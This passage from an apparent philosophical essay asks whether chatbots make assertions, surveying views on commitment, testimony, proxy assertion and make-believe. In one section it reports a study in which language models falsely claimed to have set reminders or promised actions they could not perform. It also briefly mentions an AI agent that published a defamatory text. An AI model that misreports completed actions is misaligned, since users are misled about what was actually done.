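Schlangen also runs the argument in reverse. Someone who accepts the first premise, that only persons can assert, and is sure that language models assert things must conclude that the models are persons. Few people will want to draw that conclusion, but the reversal shows that the first premise needs independent support, because the argument can't persuade anyone who is more confident that language models assert things than that only persons do.

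Schlangen's argument is based on commitment. Someone who asserts a thing without good reason must face some consequence, from mild annoyance to prison. Schlangen writes, "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." Only an individual with reasons to care for itself can suffer such consequences, and on Schlangen's view that individual must be a person.

Schlangen also compares persons with chatbots on bodies, aesthetic sense, character, freedom and rights, but the argument doesn't depend on most of these. A speaker with no aesthetic sense, for example, could still be punished for lying. The argument depends on the speaker having reasons to care for itself, so it reduces to Butlin and Viebahn's interest condition, and Schlangen cites their paper as making a very similar case. The concept of a person adds something only if nothing except a person could have such reasons.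 But a dog has reasons to care for itself, and most people don't regard dogs as persons. Dogs don't assert things either, but their lack of language can explain that.

Companies are a harder case for the first premise. A railway company can state that a line is closed, and lose credibility if it isn't. Yet it has no body and is a legal person only because the law makes it one. Schlangen anticipates this objection and replies that legal personhood ultimately depends on the responsibility of human beings, such as a chief executive. A chatbot could acquire a similar status if someone accepted that responsibility for its output, but Schlangen says no chief executive seems willing to.

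Schlangen calls what chatbots do *assertion′* ("assertion prime"). It can change what a hearer believes, but the hearer isn't entitled to the belief in the way that he would be if a person had committed to it. A tourist who repeats what a guide told him can send doubters to the guide. If he repeats what a chatbot output, Schlangen says, he may be left "holding the buck" without expecting it. Making the chatbot more accurate would reduce how often this matters, but the tourist would still have nobody to pass the challenge to. Having the chatbot cite its sources is a partial solution at best, because a model can get the citation wrong too. (A tourist who opens the cited page and checks it does have somewhere to pass the challenge.)

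### What follows when models break the norms

A guide who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can follow the knowledge rule by saying so, or by making clear that she is guessing. Chatbots could do the same, but they sometimes present a falsehood as fact.

Models also report and promise actions that they can't perform. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Many chatbots run only when a user writes to them, so they can't send reminders without a scheduling tool. Tang and colleagues call a promise *empty* if nothing in the system's tools or set-up could carry it out.

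When four small open models had no tools and no information about their set-up, 37.2% of their responses contained an empty promise and another 8.7% contained a false report of a completed action, such as "Done! I've set a reminder". The false reports matter more here because they have the form of assertions about the past. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of responses under the same conditions and made no false reports in its 5,860 responses across the whole experiment. It also judged the responses, including its own.

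The combined failure rate of 45.9% for the small models is probably somewhat too high, because the automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered acceptable. The most cautious correction for this lowers the rate to 31.5%. The rate also depends on the requests, at 26.2% for those based on real commands to voice assistants and 51.7% for those the researchers wrote from templates.

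Some of these failures occurred because the models lacked information about their own limits. When Tang and colleagues told the small models that they ran only when the user wrote and couldn't act between messages, the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. A new receptionist makes a similar mistake by promising to call back this evening without knowing that the office phones switch off at five. But when the models had a scheduling tool, the same sort of description left the failure rate unchanged, and some models still promised reminders without using the tool to set them.

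Such results don't show that the norms of assertion fail to apply to chatbots. People also guess without admitting it, and say "I've sent it" about letters they haven't posted. We say that they asserted something they shouldn't have, not that they asserted nothing, and this criticism makes sense only because the norm applies to them. Even a speaker who violates the norm very often is still bound by it, because otherwise the most habitual liars would be unable to lie.

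The differences between models also illustrate that conduct alone doesn't settle whether a system asserts things. If it did, we might have to say that GPT-6.1 Sol asserts things and the four small models don't, although they are all the same general kind of system. Good conduct is no more conclusive than bad conduct. A thermometer that went blank whenever its sensor failed would never display an unsupported reading, but it still wouldn't be asserting the temperature.

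Critics of chatbots sometimes assume an answer to this question without arguing for it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) considers a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" with no access to a calendar. It calls this an assertion that claims knowledge, and says that models trained on human feedback systematically make such assertions without access to any justification. That is a serious charge if the norm applies to the model. Otherwise, the output may be just as misleading, but the fault is like that of a broken clock, and only the people who built the model or chose to rely on it are to blame.

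## Whether people are told things by a machine or only learn from it

There are two ways a tourist can find out from his guide that it is raining. She may tell him, or he may infer it when she comes in soaking wet. If she is wet only because she fell into a fountain, he has made a mistake, but he can't complain that she misinformed him. In 1990 the philosopher Edward Craig drew a distinction of this kind between *informants*, who tell us things, and *indicators*, from which we can infer things. A person can be either, but a clock can only be an indicator. We can learn the time from a clock because its hands keep pace with the time, and nobody thinks the clock is vouching for it.

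In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks. If so, a user can learn from a chatbot that Madrid is the capital of Spain even though nobody has told him. Unlike a clock, a chatbot can defend and explain its output, as Williams and Bayne stress, but a user could treat each further answer as another reading. Almotahari also thinks animal signals may be a better comparison. A macaque's calls can reliably inform other macaques, although the macaque doesn't vouch for the information either.

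### The airport announcement

Suppose travellers hear over a loudspeaker that the flight to Madrid leaves from gate 12. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) ask why this should be an assertion when an employee says it but not when a computer produces it. The message has the same function in both cases, sounds the same to the travellers, and gives them knowledge for the same reason. They criticise Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated announcements "fake testimony", for dismissing such cases. But Fricker accepts that a traveller who discovers that the voice is artificial has no less reason to believe it. She thinks what matters is that the announcement passes on something known.

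Sanford Goldberg objects that nobody vouches for a machine's particular outputs. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer shows 38.2°C, its makers may have vouched for the thermometer in general, but not for this reading. Penny, by contrast, vouches for what she says when she tells Sam that the clinic is open.

Freiman and Miller reply with a story about a constable on patrol who wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out her laundry, who shouts to Betty's neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Her answer, "She's fine", comes back through the same people. They are responsible only for passing the message on accurately, yet the paperboy seems to have told the constable that his wife is fine.

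This reply works well for the airport but less well for a chatbot. Betty knows how she is, and somebody at the airport decided which gate the flight would use. When a chatbot answers a question that nobody has asked before, there may be no one in Betty's position. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" falls in between, because many people have vouched for it, but none of them has done so to this user.

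### Quasi-testimony

Freiman and Miller don't conclude that machines testify just as people do. They introduce the term *quasi-testimony*, which they use interchangeably with "quasi-assertion". On their definition, a machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony in a given context if and only if

1. its makers designed it to produce the output in a way that strikes people as sufficiently like testimony;
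2. the output conforms to an epistemic norm (a rule about knowledge or evidence) that derives from the norm for human testimony in that context, or sufficiently resembles it.

The definition covers airport announcements and the date stamp on a photograph. The stamp is only digits, but people read it as if someone had said when the photograph was taken. The definition excludes the photograph itself, ultrasound images and graphs of heartbeats, because these aren't linguistic. It also excludes measurements that need interpreting.

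If a date stamp counts as quasi-testimony, a digital clock presumably does too, and a clock was the standard example of an indicator. So an output can be quasi-testimony even though the machine is not an informant. Freiman and Miller might say that people have *quasi-trust* in such devices, which means they think the device *ought* to be right and don't merely predict from its past performance that it will be. But people also think an ordinary clock ought to show the right time, and complain to the shop when it doesn't.

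The second condition, that quasi-testimony must *conform* to a norm of testimony, causes a different problem. An engineer told Freiman and Miller that the message "your call is third in line" may not give the caller's real place, because the designers may pick a number that will keep people from hanging up. Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler had proposed that a machine can assert something only if its output could be insincere in this way. Freiman and Miller find that too strict, since it would exclude simple airport announcements. But their own condition excludes the false queue message, even though it deceives callers precisely because they take it as testimony. It would be better to require only that the norm apply to the output, as it does to what a human liar says.

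With that change, much of what chatbots output probably qualifies. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) later offered a definition aimed at chatbots. An output is "AI-testimony" if it expresses a proposition, if no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and if people experience it as similar to human testimony. The definition deliberately avoids crediting the system with human-like agency, so meeting all three conditions doesn't settle whether the system has told anybody anything.

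In 2020 Freiman and Miller listed four differences between machines and human testifiers. Machines didn't joke, they kept to scripts, and they made errors that no person would make, as when a computer charged a driver 81 billion dollars for a tank of fuel. The fourth difference was that human testifiers have moral worth and machines don't. Today's chatbots joke and change the subject easily, so the first two differences have largely disappeared. Freiman and Miller say little about why moral worth should matter to assertion, but Almotahari builds an argument on a similar idea.

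### Assertion as cooperation

Almotahari uses "assertion" for one particular way of passing on knowledge, in which speakers give their word. He argues in six steps that language models can't do this:

1. A cooperative speaker must have *discursive respect* for the hearer.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that paradigmatically successful assertions do.
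5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

"Cooperative" is used here in the sense of Grice's later work. Partners in a conversation make the contributions that its accepted purpose calls for, usually by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Someone with discursive respect is disposed to give the hearer's goal in the conversation its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. This needn't involve admiration. Almotahari adapts the idea from Stephen Darwall, whose example is a boxer who respects his opponent's left hook because ignoring it would get him into trouble. A guide with discursive respect sees that the tourist is looking for his embassy and says what will help him find it.

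Almotahari argues for the second step indirectly, from what we owe to people who cooperate with us. If the guide lets the tourist's goal limit what she says, and he gives her goals no weight, he takes advantage of her. Discursive respect therefore creates an obligation to return it. If a man at a station asks a lost-looking stranger whether she needs help and, when she begins to explain, says he was only curious and wishes her luck, he treats her badly. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering doesn't owe it an apology. If the chatbot had discursive respect for him, he would owe it some consideration, so Almotahari concludes that it has no such respect.

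Freiman and Miller avoid the word "assertion" and say that machines make quasi-assertions, which inform people in the same way. Almotahari thinks this doesn't help. If quasi-assertions depend on cooperation to pass on knowledge, machines can't make them either, for the reasons already given. If they don't depend on it, they pass on knowledge in a different way than people do when they give their word.

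Someone who thinks machines can tell people things might then appeal to "quasi-respect", a state that plays the same role as respect but doesn't require human psychology. Almotahari replies that any state with the same role in cooperation would also oblige the hearer to reciprocate. Since we have no such obligation to chatbots, he concludes that they don't have quasi-respect either.

### What we owe a chatbot

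Closing a browser tab is a poor test of what we owe a chatbot. Leaving a person in mid-sentence is rude partly because she expects the conversation to continue until both sides are ready to stop. But everyone understands that a chatbot's user may stop at any time, just as a reader may put down a letter halfway through, however considerate its writer was. A better test is a user who deliberately hides what he wants to know, so that none of the answers can help him. This would be unfair to a human guide, but few people would call it unfair to a chatbot, so Almotahari's judgment still holds.

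Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video-game players who feel uncomfortable about hurting a virtual dog, though they know it isn't real. Freiman and Miller describe an 86-year-old British woman who began her Google searches with "please" and ended them with "thank you" because she assumed a person at Google's headquarters looked after the searches. She meant her courtesy for that person, so her case doesn't suggest that we owe courtesy to the search engine.

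It is less clear what follows if we owe chatbots nothing. A system might adjust its output to the hearer's goal and still not be something we can take advantage of or treat unfairly. Almotahari suggests that we owe language models no discursive respect because disrespect can't harm them, for example by making them feel small. (This brings him close to Butlin and Viebahn, who argue that an asserter must be sanctionable.) But if that is the reason, we would owe them nothing even if their output responded perfectly to what we wanted to know. We therefore couldn't infer anything about how they produce answers from the fact that we owe them nothing.

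Almotahari can insist that a state which creates no obligation isn't discursive respect. But then his argument works only if the obligation helps explain how people gain knowledge from assertions, which seems doubtful. The tourist learns where his embassy is because the guide knows and attends to his question. His owing her something in return doesn't seem to add to the explanation.

He also gives a more direct reason for the second step. Language models output falsehoods because, in the words of a paper he quotes, they are trained to produce "plausible sentence continuations", whether or not they are correct. This describes base models better than fine-tuned chatbots. Fine-tuning might produce only an imitation of concern for the user's goals, but the fact that models are trained for plausibility isn't enough to show that.

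### The restriction to ideal cases

Almotahari studies only assertions that go as they should, just as a chemist studies pure samples to learn the nature of gold. He can therefore set aside the case of a toddler who says "zoo!" when her father asks about her day. Very young children aren't cooperative speakers in Grice's sense, so they make no assertions in Almotahari's technical sense. He doesn't object to calling their remarks assertions in everyday talk, just as he doesn't object to calling tomatoes vegetables.

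He accepts that children pass on knowledge, though in a different way from cooperative adults. A chatbot that makes no assertions in the technical sense could still pass on knowledge as a toddler does, which many people would call telling someone something. His argument therefore distinguishes chatbots from ideal speakers but doesn't show that chatbots are merely indicators.

The restriction also affects the fifth step. Imagine a bored ticket clerk who doesn't care whether his customers catch their trains. He says that the Madrid train leaves at ten, and a customer learns this from him. On Almotahari's argument, the clerk can assert this, because he is *able* to cooperate even if he isn't trying to. But the customer seems to learn the departure time by taking the clerk's word for it, without any respect from the clerk. Almotahari says that finding out about such indifference would undermine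 the hearer's reason to believe the speaker, unless the hearer had independent evidence that the speaker was reliable. The customer may have such evidence, for example that the clerk would lose his job if he kept giving wrong times.

One could reply that the clerk does respect the customer's goal, since he answered the customer's question. But this weaker kind of respect requires only fitting one's words to the hearer's question, and a chatbot comes closer to doing that than to having real concern for the hearer. Many ordinary cases of telling don't involve such concern. A sceptic who says that chatbots lack even the weaker respect therefore needs another reason, and Almotahari's is again that we would owe chatbots something in return.

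Almotahari also questions whether language models know what sentences mean. Michael Dummett compared truth with winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't fully grasp what winning is. Almotahari argues that, similarly, understanding truth requires knowing how to use it to regulate assertion, and that models without discursive respect don't know this. He considers the objection that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it, like a violinist with an injured hand. He replies that the violinist only needs her injury to heal, while a model would have to gain something it has never had. Even if he is right, the model's sentences could still be true, because English words have a history that doesn't depend on what the model understands.

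### A theorem signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page mathematics paper signed "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the *invariant subspace problem*, which concerns operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector. An operator leaves a subspace invariant if it never takes a vector out of that subspace. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator leaves some line invariant. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) leaves invariant some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't.

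*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the operator as a limit of simpler ones built from larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. The proof supposes that the operator has an invariant subspace of the kind the theorem rules out and derives a contradiction. A mathematician who follows each step can know that the theorem is true without taking Claude's word for it. She would gain the same knowledge from the five pages if a person had signed them or if they were unsigned.

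Mathematicians treat one another's results in much the same way. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo, both experts, announced a proof that the answer to this problem was yes. A few days later a gap was found in their argument, and they withdrew the paper. They had sincerely presented their result as true, but it still needed a working proof.

Readers who can't follow the argument can rely on a computer check, because Anthropic also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, a proof for human readers skips obvious steps, while a Lean proof must include every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which three separate checking programs accepted. These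 programs are indicators in Craig's sense. We can tell from their output that the proof is valid because they would have rejected an invalid one.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that no machine verifies that the theorem stated in Lean is the one stated in the paper, so people still have to check this. Go Check Yourself therefore traced the formal definitions back to their basic terms and found that they do describe the Hilbert-space problem. It also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, and confirmed that the proof then failed. A reader who hasn't repeated this work takes the auditors' word for it. She knows the theorem partly because people have told her things, but Claude need not have told her anything.

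Longer proofs make readers depend more on such checks. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had worked out with Claude. He said it took up more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Hardly anyone could read that much, so nearly everyone has to rely on the checking programs and on the people who examine what the programs have checked.

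A chatbot's answer often comes without proof or other support. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about polynomial functions. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified it by the next morning. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what most mathematicians had believed before a counterexample was found. Claude's reply rejected the question's premise and wrongly described the conjecture as still open.

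Cook already knew better, but a user who didn't would have found nothing in that reply to check. He could only have considered how reliable the chatbot usually is. Its usual reliability may be a good reason to believe "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but it is a poor reason to believe an answer about last week's mathematics, which the system may have no information about.

Sparrow et al. (2025) say in *The Testimony Gap* that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong. Tree rings can justify a belief about a tree's age, though nobody accepts responsibility for them. A chatbot with a good record on capital cities can likewise give a user reason to believe what it outputs about Madrid. Responsibility matters more when the user wants someone to answer for a particular claim, because a good record doesn't provide such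 a person.

Claude may still have asserted the theorem. A human mathematician who publishes a proof asserts her theorem, even though her readers needn't rely on her word. But the case shows that people can gain knowledge from a machine's sentences without the machine telling them anything, so the fact that we learn from chatbots is weak evidence that they assert things.

Readers do have to take one part of the paper on trust. According to a closing note, an internal Claude model obtained the proof on 14 November 2026, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. Checking every line of the mathematics would not show whether this account is true. If Claude can't give its word, readers can only be relying on Anthropic's.

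## Three intermediate answers: assertion by proxy, pretended assertion and partial assertion

Even if Claude can't give its word, the closing note on its mathematics paper may count as Anthropic's word, because Anthropic published it. Several philosophers think machines can speak on behalf of people or companies in this way. Others think users pretend that chatbots assert things, and still others think chatbots do part of what an asserter does. All of them are trying to explain why chatbots seem to assert things despite failing some of the conditions that human speakers meet.

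Williams and Bayne think that anyone who denies that chatbots assert things should give such an explanation, and they complain that earlier critics don't. They offer three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. First, a chatbot's factual answers plausibly have the function of informing people. Second, an advanced chatbot can defend, explain and retract those answers. Third, the same chatbot can state that Madrid is the capital of Spain, ask when the user is travelling, recommend a museum, warn him about the heat in August and quote a poem, and it is natural to describe these as different speech acts.

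Williams and Bayne don't infer from this behaviour alone that chatbots are asserters. But the behaviour goes far beyond anything that clocks, thermometers and recorded messages do, so we overlook this difference if we deny that chatbots assert and treat them just like those devices.

### Speaking on somebody else's behalf

A *proxy assertion* is one that somebody makes through another's words, as a minister does through a spokesperson. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied this idea to machines. He imagines that Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands available, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak well enough to buy the flour, but Bart is the person to ask why they bought whole wheat. Nickel thinks a machine can similarly choose the words while a person or company is responsible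 for what it does with them.

The machines Nickel had in mind turn data into text, like a program that gives doctors a morning update on a baby in intensive care. Google Maps could produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, including a remark about a roundabout at step 110. Perhaps no human had ever considered those directions, so Nickel credits the system with their content. By contrast, the designer of a thermometer can say in advance what it will show at any temperature, so the thermometer adds no content of its own.

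Nickel calls anything that originates messages in this way a *speech actant*, whether or not it is a person. He also requires that it usually respond to evidence and relevance, and that its messages could be insincere. Bernard Williams thought a machine whose output didn't match its inner state would simply have broken down. Nickel's counterexample is a navigation system whose engineers take money from a coffee retailer to send drivers past its shops. The system isn't broken, and we can explain its false directions only by what the engineers wanted. This is a good reply, but the insincerity belongs to the engineers and the retailer, so the example works less well for a machine that doesn't speak on others' behalf.

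Green and Michel (2022) make the idea more precise in *What Might Machines Mean?*. They start with a human clerk who writes to a taxpayer on behalf of the State of Missouri, stating that he still owes $198. The state's tax laws already commit it to demanding a certain sum from each person, and the clerk applies that commitment to one case. (People can be committed to things they haven't asserted. Someone who asserted in October 2020 that Joe Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won was committed, once he had won, to the claim that he would tackle it, though she had never asserted that outright.) The clerk needs authority and has to stay within the state's commitments, but Green and Michel argue that she doesn't need the intention Grice described, that the taxpayer come to believe something by recognising what she intends.

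Green and Michel then replace the clerk with two imaginary machines. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and writes to the drivers, telling one, for example, that they were travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 80 and must pay 50 euros. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, predicts accidents from weather forecasts and ten years of traffic statistics, questions drivers about their reasons, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it has no objectives. They think the best way to explain RobotCop's behaviour would be to attribute beliefs and objectives to it, so it could assert things on behalf of the police. They claim that engineers could build such a machine, but not that anyone had.

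Green and Michel's argument has a problem as stated. One premise is that a machine performs speech acts whenever it signals something as a proxy and stays within the commitments of its *principal*, the party it speaks for. Traffic I does this, so the premise would make it an asserter after all. Green and Michel can add that the machine must have objectives, but then having objectives seems to matter more than being a proxy. Which machine composed the letter makes little difference to the driver, because either way the municipality has told him that he owes 50 euros.

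Arora's version of the proxy view is broader. Williams and Bayne describe it as requiring so little of the machine that talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions too. This is consistent with the proxy view, which attributes the assertion to the people behind the device. But Arora's version doesn't help explain why chatbots seem so much more like asserters than talking clocks do.

### Finding the principal

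Lisa speaks for Bart and the tax clerk for Missouri, but Williams and Bayne see no clear candidate for the principal when a general-purpose chatbot answers a tourist with "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They follow Freiman, who emphasises that people play no direct part in generating such answers. Nobody chose the sentence about Madrid for this tourist, whereas somebody chose the words of a recorded "Please mind the gap", and a phone that reads out a text from your brother passes on his words.

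The company behind the chatbot could be the principal if it endorsed all the answers in advance, as the police department in effect endorses its fines. A business that uses a chatbot to deal with customers may be in this position. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a German court has rejected the defence that such a chatbot is a third party. But developers of general-purpose chatbots commonly warn users that the answers may be wrong, which is nearly the opposite of endorsing them.

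Even a blanket endorsement may not amount to assertion. Suppose a company promises to compensate anyone its chatbot misleads. It has accepted responsibility for sentences that nobody at the company has read, but it hasn't claimed that each of them is true, any more than an insurer claims that a house won't burn down. On Marsili's definition, an asserter must both present a proposition as true and become committed to it. A defender of the proxy view could say that the chatbot's words present the proposition as true and the company becomes committed to it. That may be right, but the defender would have to argue that two parties can together make an assertion that neither makes alone.

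Sometimes the user is the principal. A student who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an email to her tutor asserts what it says. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reports the philosopher Ruyant's concession that generated text becomes a dissertation, an email or a piece of news when people appropriate it. The assertion then happens when somebody adopts the text, which may be long after the chatbot produced it. Adoption can't explain the tourist's exchange, because he has no answer to adopt until the chatbot has given him one, and he isn't trying to tell himself where the capital is.

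The principal is even harder to identify when software agents publish text on their own. *The AI agent that bit back*, from the German research institute HIIG, discusses the Shambaugh case, in which an AI agent produced a defamatory text. HIIG suggests placing accountability at the level of system design when no human has decided what an agent would say. That may be sensible policy, but designing a system carelessly is a different wrong from defaming somebody. Just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, a designer may be accountable for a defamatory text without having defamed anyone.

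Even if we do find a principal, Butlin and Viebahn have a further objection to the proxy view, which Williams and Bayne take up. A proxy who reads out a script is only a channel for the principal's assertion. But a minister's spokesperson who may choose her own words decides how to represent the minister's view. She therefore asserts something herself, at least about what the minister thinks, and we can blame her if she gets it wrong. If a chatbot is like the script reader, the proxy view leaves out the flexible behaviour that made chatbots look like asserters. If it is like the spokesperson, it must itself meet the conditions on assertion, which the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

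Green and Michel's example of the tax clerk suggests a partial answer. She chooses her words, but the law determines what she may demand, so she needs less judgment than a minister's spokesperson. Lisa can also buy flour without being able to speak for Bart about anything else. A machine with a narrow task might likewise need only modest abilities. The answer doesn't extend to a chatbot that answers questions about geography, cooking and the history of chess, because no company has prior commitments on all these subjects for the chatbot to apply.

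### Speech acts for which nobody answers

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that the proxy view leaves nobody responsible for many speech acts. The philosopher Andreas Matthias drew attention to *responsibility gaps* in 2004. In one of his examples, an office lift learns from passenger flow how to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Critics reply that such events are accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to find anyone responsible.

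Löhr thinks this reply doesn't work for speech. A guide who tells a tourist that the bank opens on Sundays is responsible to the tourist, not to the public at large, for the truth of that claim. If the bank is shut, the tourist is the one who can demand an apology or an excuse. Löhr finds it hard to make sense of assertions and promises without such obligations between particular people, so he doesn't think we can treat a false assertion as a mere accident.

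Löhr's main example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary successor to Amazon's voice assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home. The manual warns that it will make mistakes and may take a year to adapt. If the owner uses it to order chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology, so here the assistant is a proxy. But suppose it wrongly reports that the sun is shining, or promises to buy a new product on its release and then doesn't. The device works as advertised, and Amazon's technicians find no fault and can't discover why it failed to place the order. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't answerable for these utterances, and the assistant doesn't seem capable of answering for them either.

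He therefore concludes that either such machines don't really speak, in which case we have no language to describe what they do, or we must broaden our concept of responsibility to cover them. He finds the second option more attractive.

The alternative is less drastic than Löhr suggests. We can say that the assistant produced a false statement about the weather without saying that anyone asserted it. Drivers already talk about what the satnav "says" without expecting an apology for a wrong turn. If the assistant asserted nothing, it took on no obligation to tell its user the truth. Amazon may still owe him a working product, but there is no assertion for anyone to answer for. The gap exists only if chatbots assert things, so it can't help to show that they do.

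Sparrow et al. reach the opposite verdict from a similar starting point. They argue that asserting is an action and that only moral agents can give and evaluate reasons in a conversation. If machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't be accountable for the quality of their outputs as evidence, so the responsibility gap leads to a "testimony gap". They also worry that we might start to hold people responsible for claims they never asserted. The proxy view encourages this mistake if we assign every output to whichever person or company is most closely connected to it.

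Broadening the concept of responsibility might still be useful. Löhr points out that users probably want to hold a chatbot to account, at least so that the conversation can build on mostly true statements. A chatbot that keeps track of its answers and corrects them on request is responsible in this thin sense. But the tourist who finds the bank shut wants more than a correction, and responsibility in this sense doesn't mean that anyone owed him the truth.

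### Pretending that somebody is speaking

On a different view, nobody asserts anything when a chatbot answers a question, and users mostly know this. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that users are playing a game of make-believe. He relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of fiction, in which a *prop* is a real object that determines what the players should imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabbed Caesar with a banana, the audience would imagine a dagger, whatever the banana's grower had intended. Similarly, a text can lead readers to imagine that somebody is telling them something, even if nobody meant anything by it.

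People can use such games to learn about the world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to picture Italy as a boot so that we can find the town. Likewise, a tourist who "asks" a chatbot about Spain plays along to learn a fact. Mallory holds that if the tourist then tells his wife that the chatbot says Madrid is the capital, his report is literally false, because the chatbot says so only within the game. His wife still learns what the capital is.

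Mallory's best-known example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, mostly by turning the patient's remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that it could produce "delusional thinking in quite normal people". Mallory doubts this, because if the secretary had believed that DOCTOR was a person, she should also have believed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she wanted privacy because she was typing about her private life.

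This is a plausible account of the secretary, and Mallory accepts that some other people are deceived, such as those who argue with a bot on social media without realising what it is. But he also holds that chatbot output is literally meaningless, which is hard to accept if English words keep their reference because of their history. His view doesn't depend on that claim, since a fictionalist could grant that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true statement and say that users pretend only that someone has asserted it.

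Even in this weaker form, the view is about what users do, which doesn't settle whether the chatbot asserts anything. Suppose a theatre audience mistakes a real doctor for an actress and plays along when she announces that a man in the third row is having a stroke. She has still asserted that he is having one. If chatbots don't assert anything, make-believe can explain why they seem to. But to show that they don't, Mallory needs his other premises, such as his claims that current chatbots lack intentions and don't follow conventions.

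Williams and Bayne object that the view treats chatbots like pocket calculators. Mallory makes the comparison himself. He argues that we can use a calculator only by treating the marks on its display as numerals, although the calculator does not understand numerals, and he thinks we pretend that it answers our questions. He compares the progress from calculators to chatbots with the progress in computer games since Pac-Man. Modern game characters have motives and expressive faces, which makes them more convincing but no more real. Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots have become more like human speakers in substance as well as appearance.

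Mallory has a partial defence, because he separates what a network represents from whether its text means anything. A parrot's brain may represent a biscuit even if the parrot's "biscuit" means nothing. So he could accept that chatbots have belief-like states, which calculators lack, and still deny that these give their output meaning. That seems fair as a point about meaning, but it is less convincing about assertion, because on many theories a speaker's ability to believe what she says is part of what makes her an asserter. On those theories, belief-like states would bring chatbots closer to asserting than calculators are.

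Ruyant's recent version of the view, which *Grounding Without Corrective Control* also describes, distinguishes machines by how they learn. He regards chatbot outputs as props because a language model represents what would be appropriate to say, not how things are. He allows that this holds only to the extent that the system doesn't learn from direct contact with the world. A model trained on camera images or the results of its own actions would fit his account less well than one trained only on text.

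### A character and the system that plays it

People also describe the chatbot itself as pretending, with the model playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. Mallory distinguishes ELIZA, the program, from DOCTOR, the character it generated, but he thinks that ELIZA no more intended to represent DOCTOR than a doll intends to represent a baby. Saying that a model *plays* the assistant claims more, because it implies that the model does some of the pretending, as an actor does and a doll does not.

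Even if the assistant is a character, its assertions could also be the model's own, because people can assert things in character. They don't always do so. An actor who says "Alas, poor Yorick!" on stage asserts nothing about Yorick. But suppose a guide at a palace in Madrid dresses as Philip II and tells visitors, "I moved my court here in 1561, and the gift shop closes at five." She isn't claiming to have moved a court, but she is vouching for the date and the closing time, and visitors who find the shop shut at four can complain to her after she has taken off the costume. A character's words can also be the performer's assertions, as long as the performer stands behind them outside the performance.

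Experiments can partly settle whether a model stands behind its character's words in any such way. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, a prompt to play Charles Darwin hardly changed what the model internally represented as true, so what it output as Darwin was not its own view even in a weak sense. A model's factual answers as an ordinary assistant usually match what it internally represents as true, so they are better candidates for its own assertions. The distinction is less clear after longer training in a character.

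Another advantage the costumed guide has over a chatbot is being the same person before and after the show. Mallory notes that Siri has remained the same character while its makers have changed the underlying software. If a company replaces the model but keeps the name and manner, a user who objects to something the assistant output last year is addressing a system that didn't produce it. The commitment can stay with the character, as it stays with an office when a new minister takes over. But the new minister can decide to honour it, whereas the character can decide things only through whichever model is playing it.

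### Having some of what assertion takes

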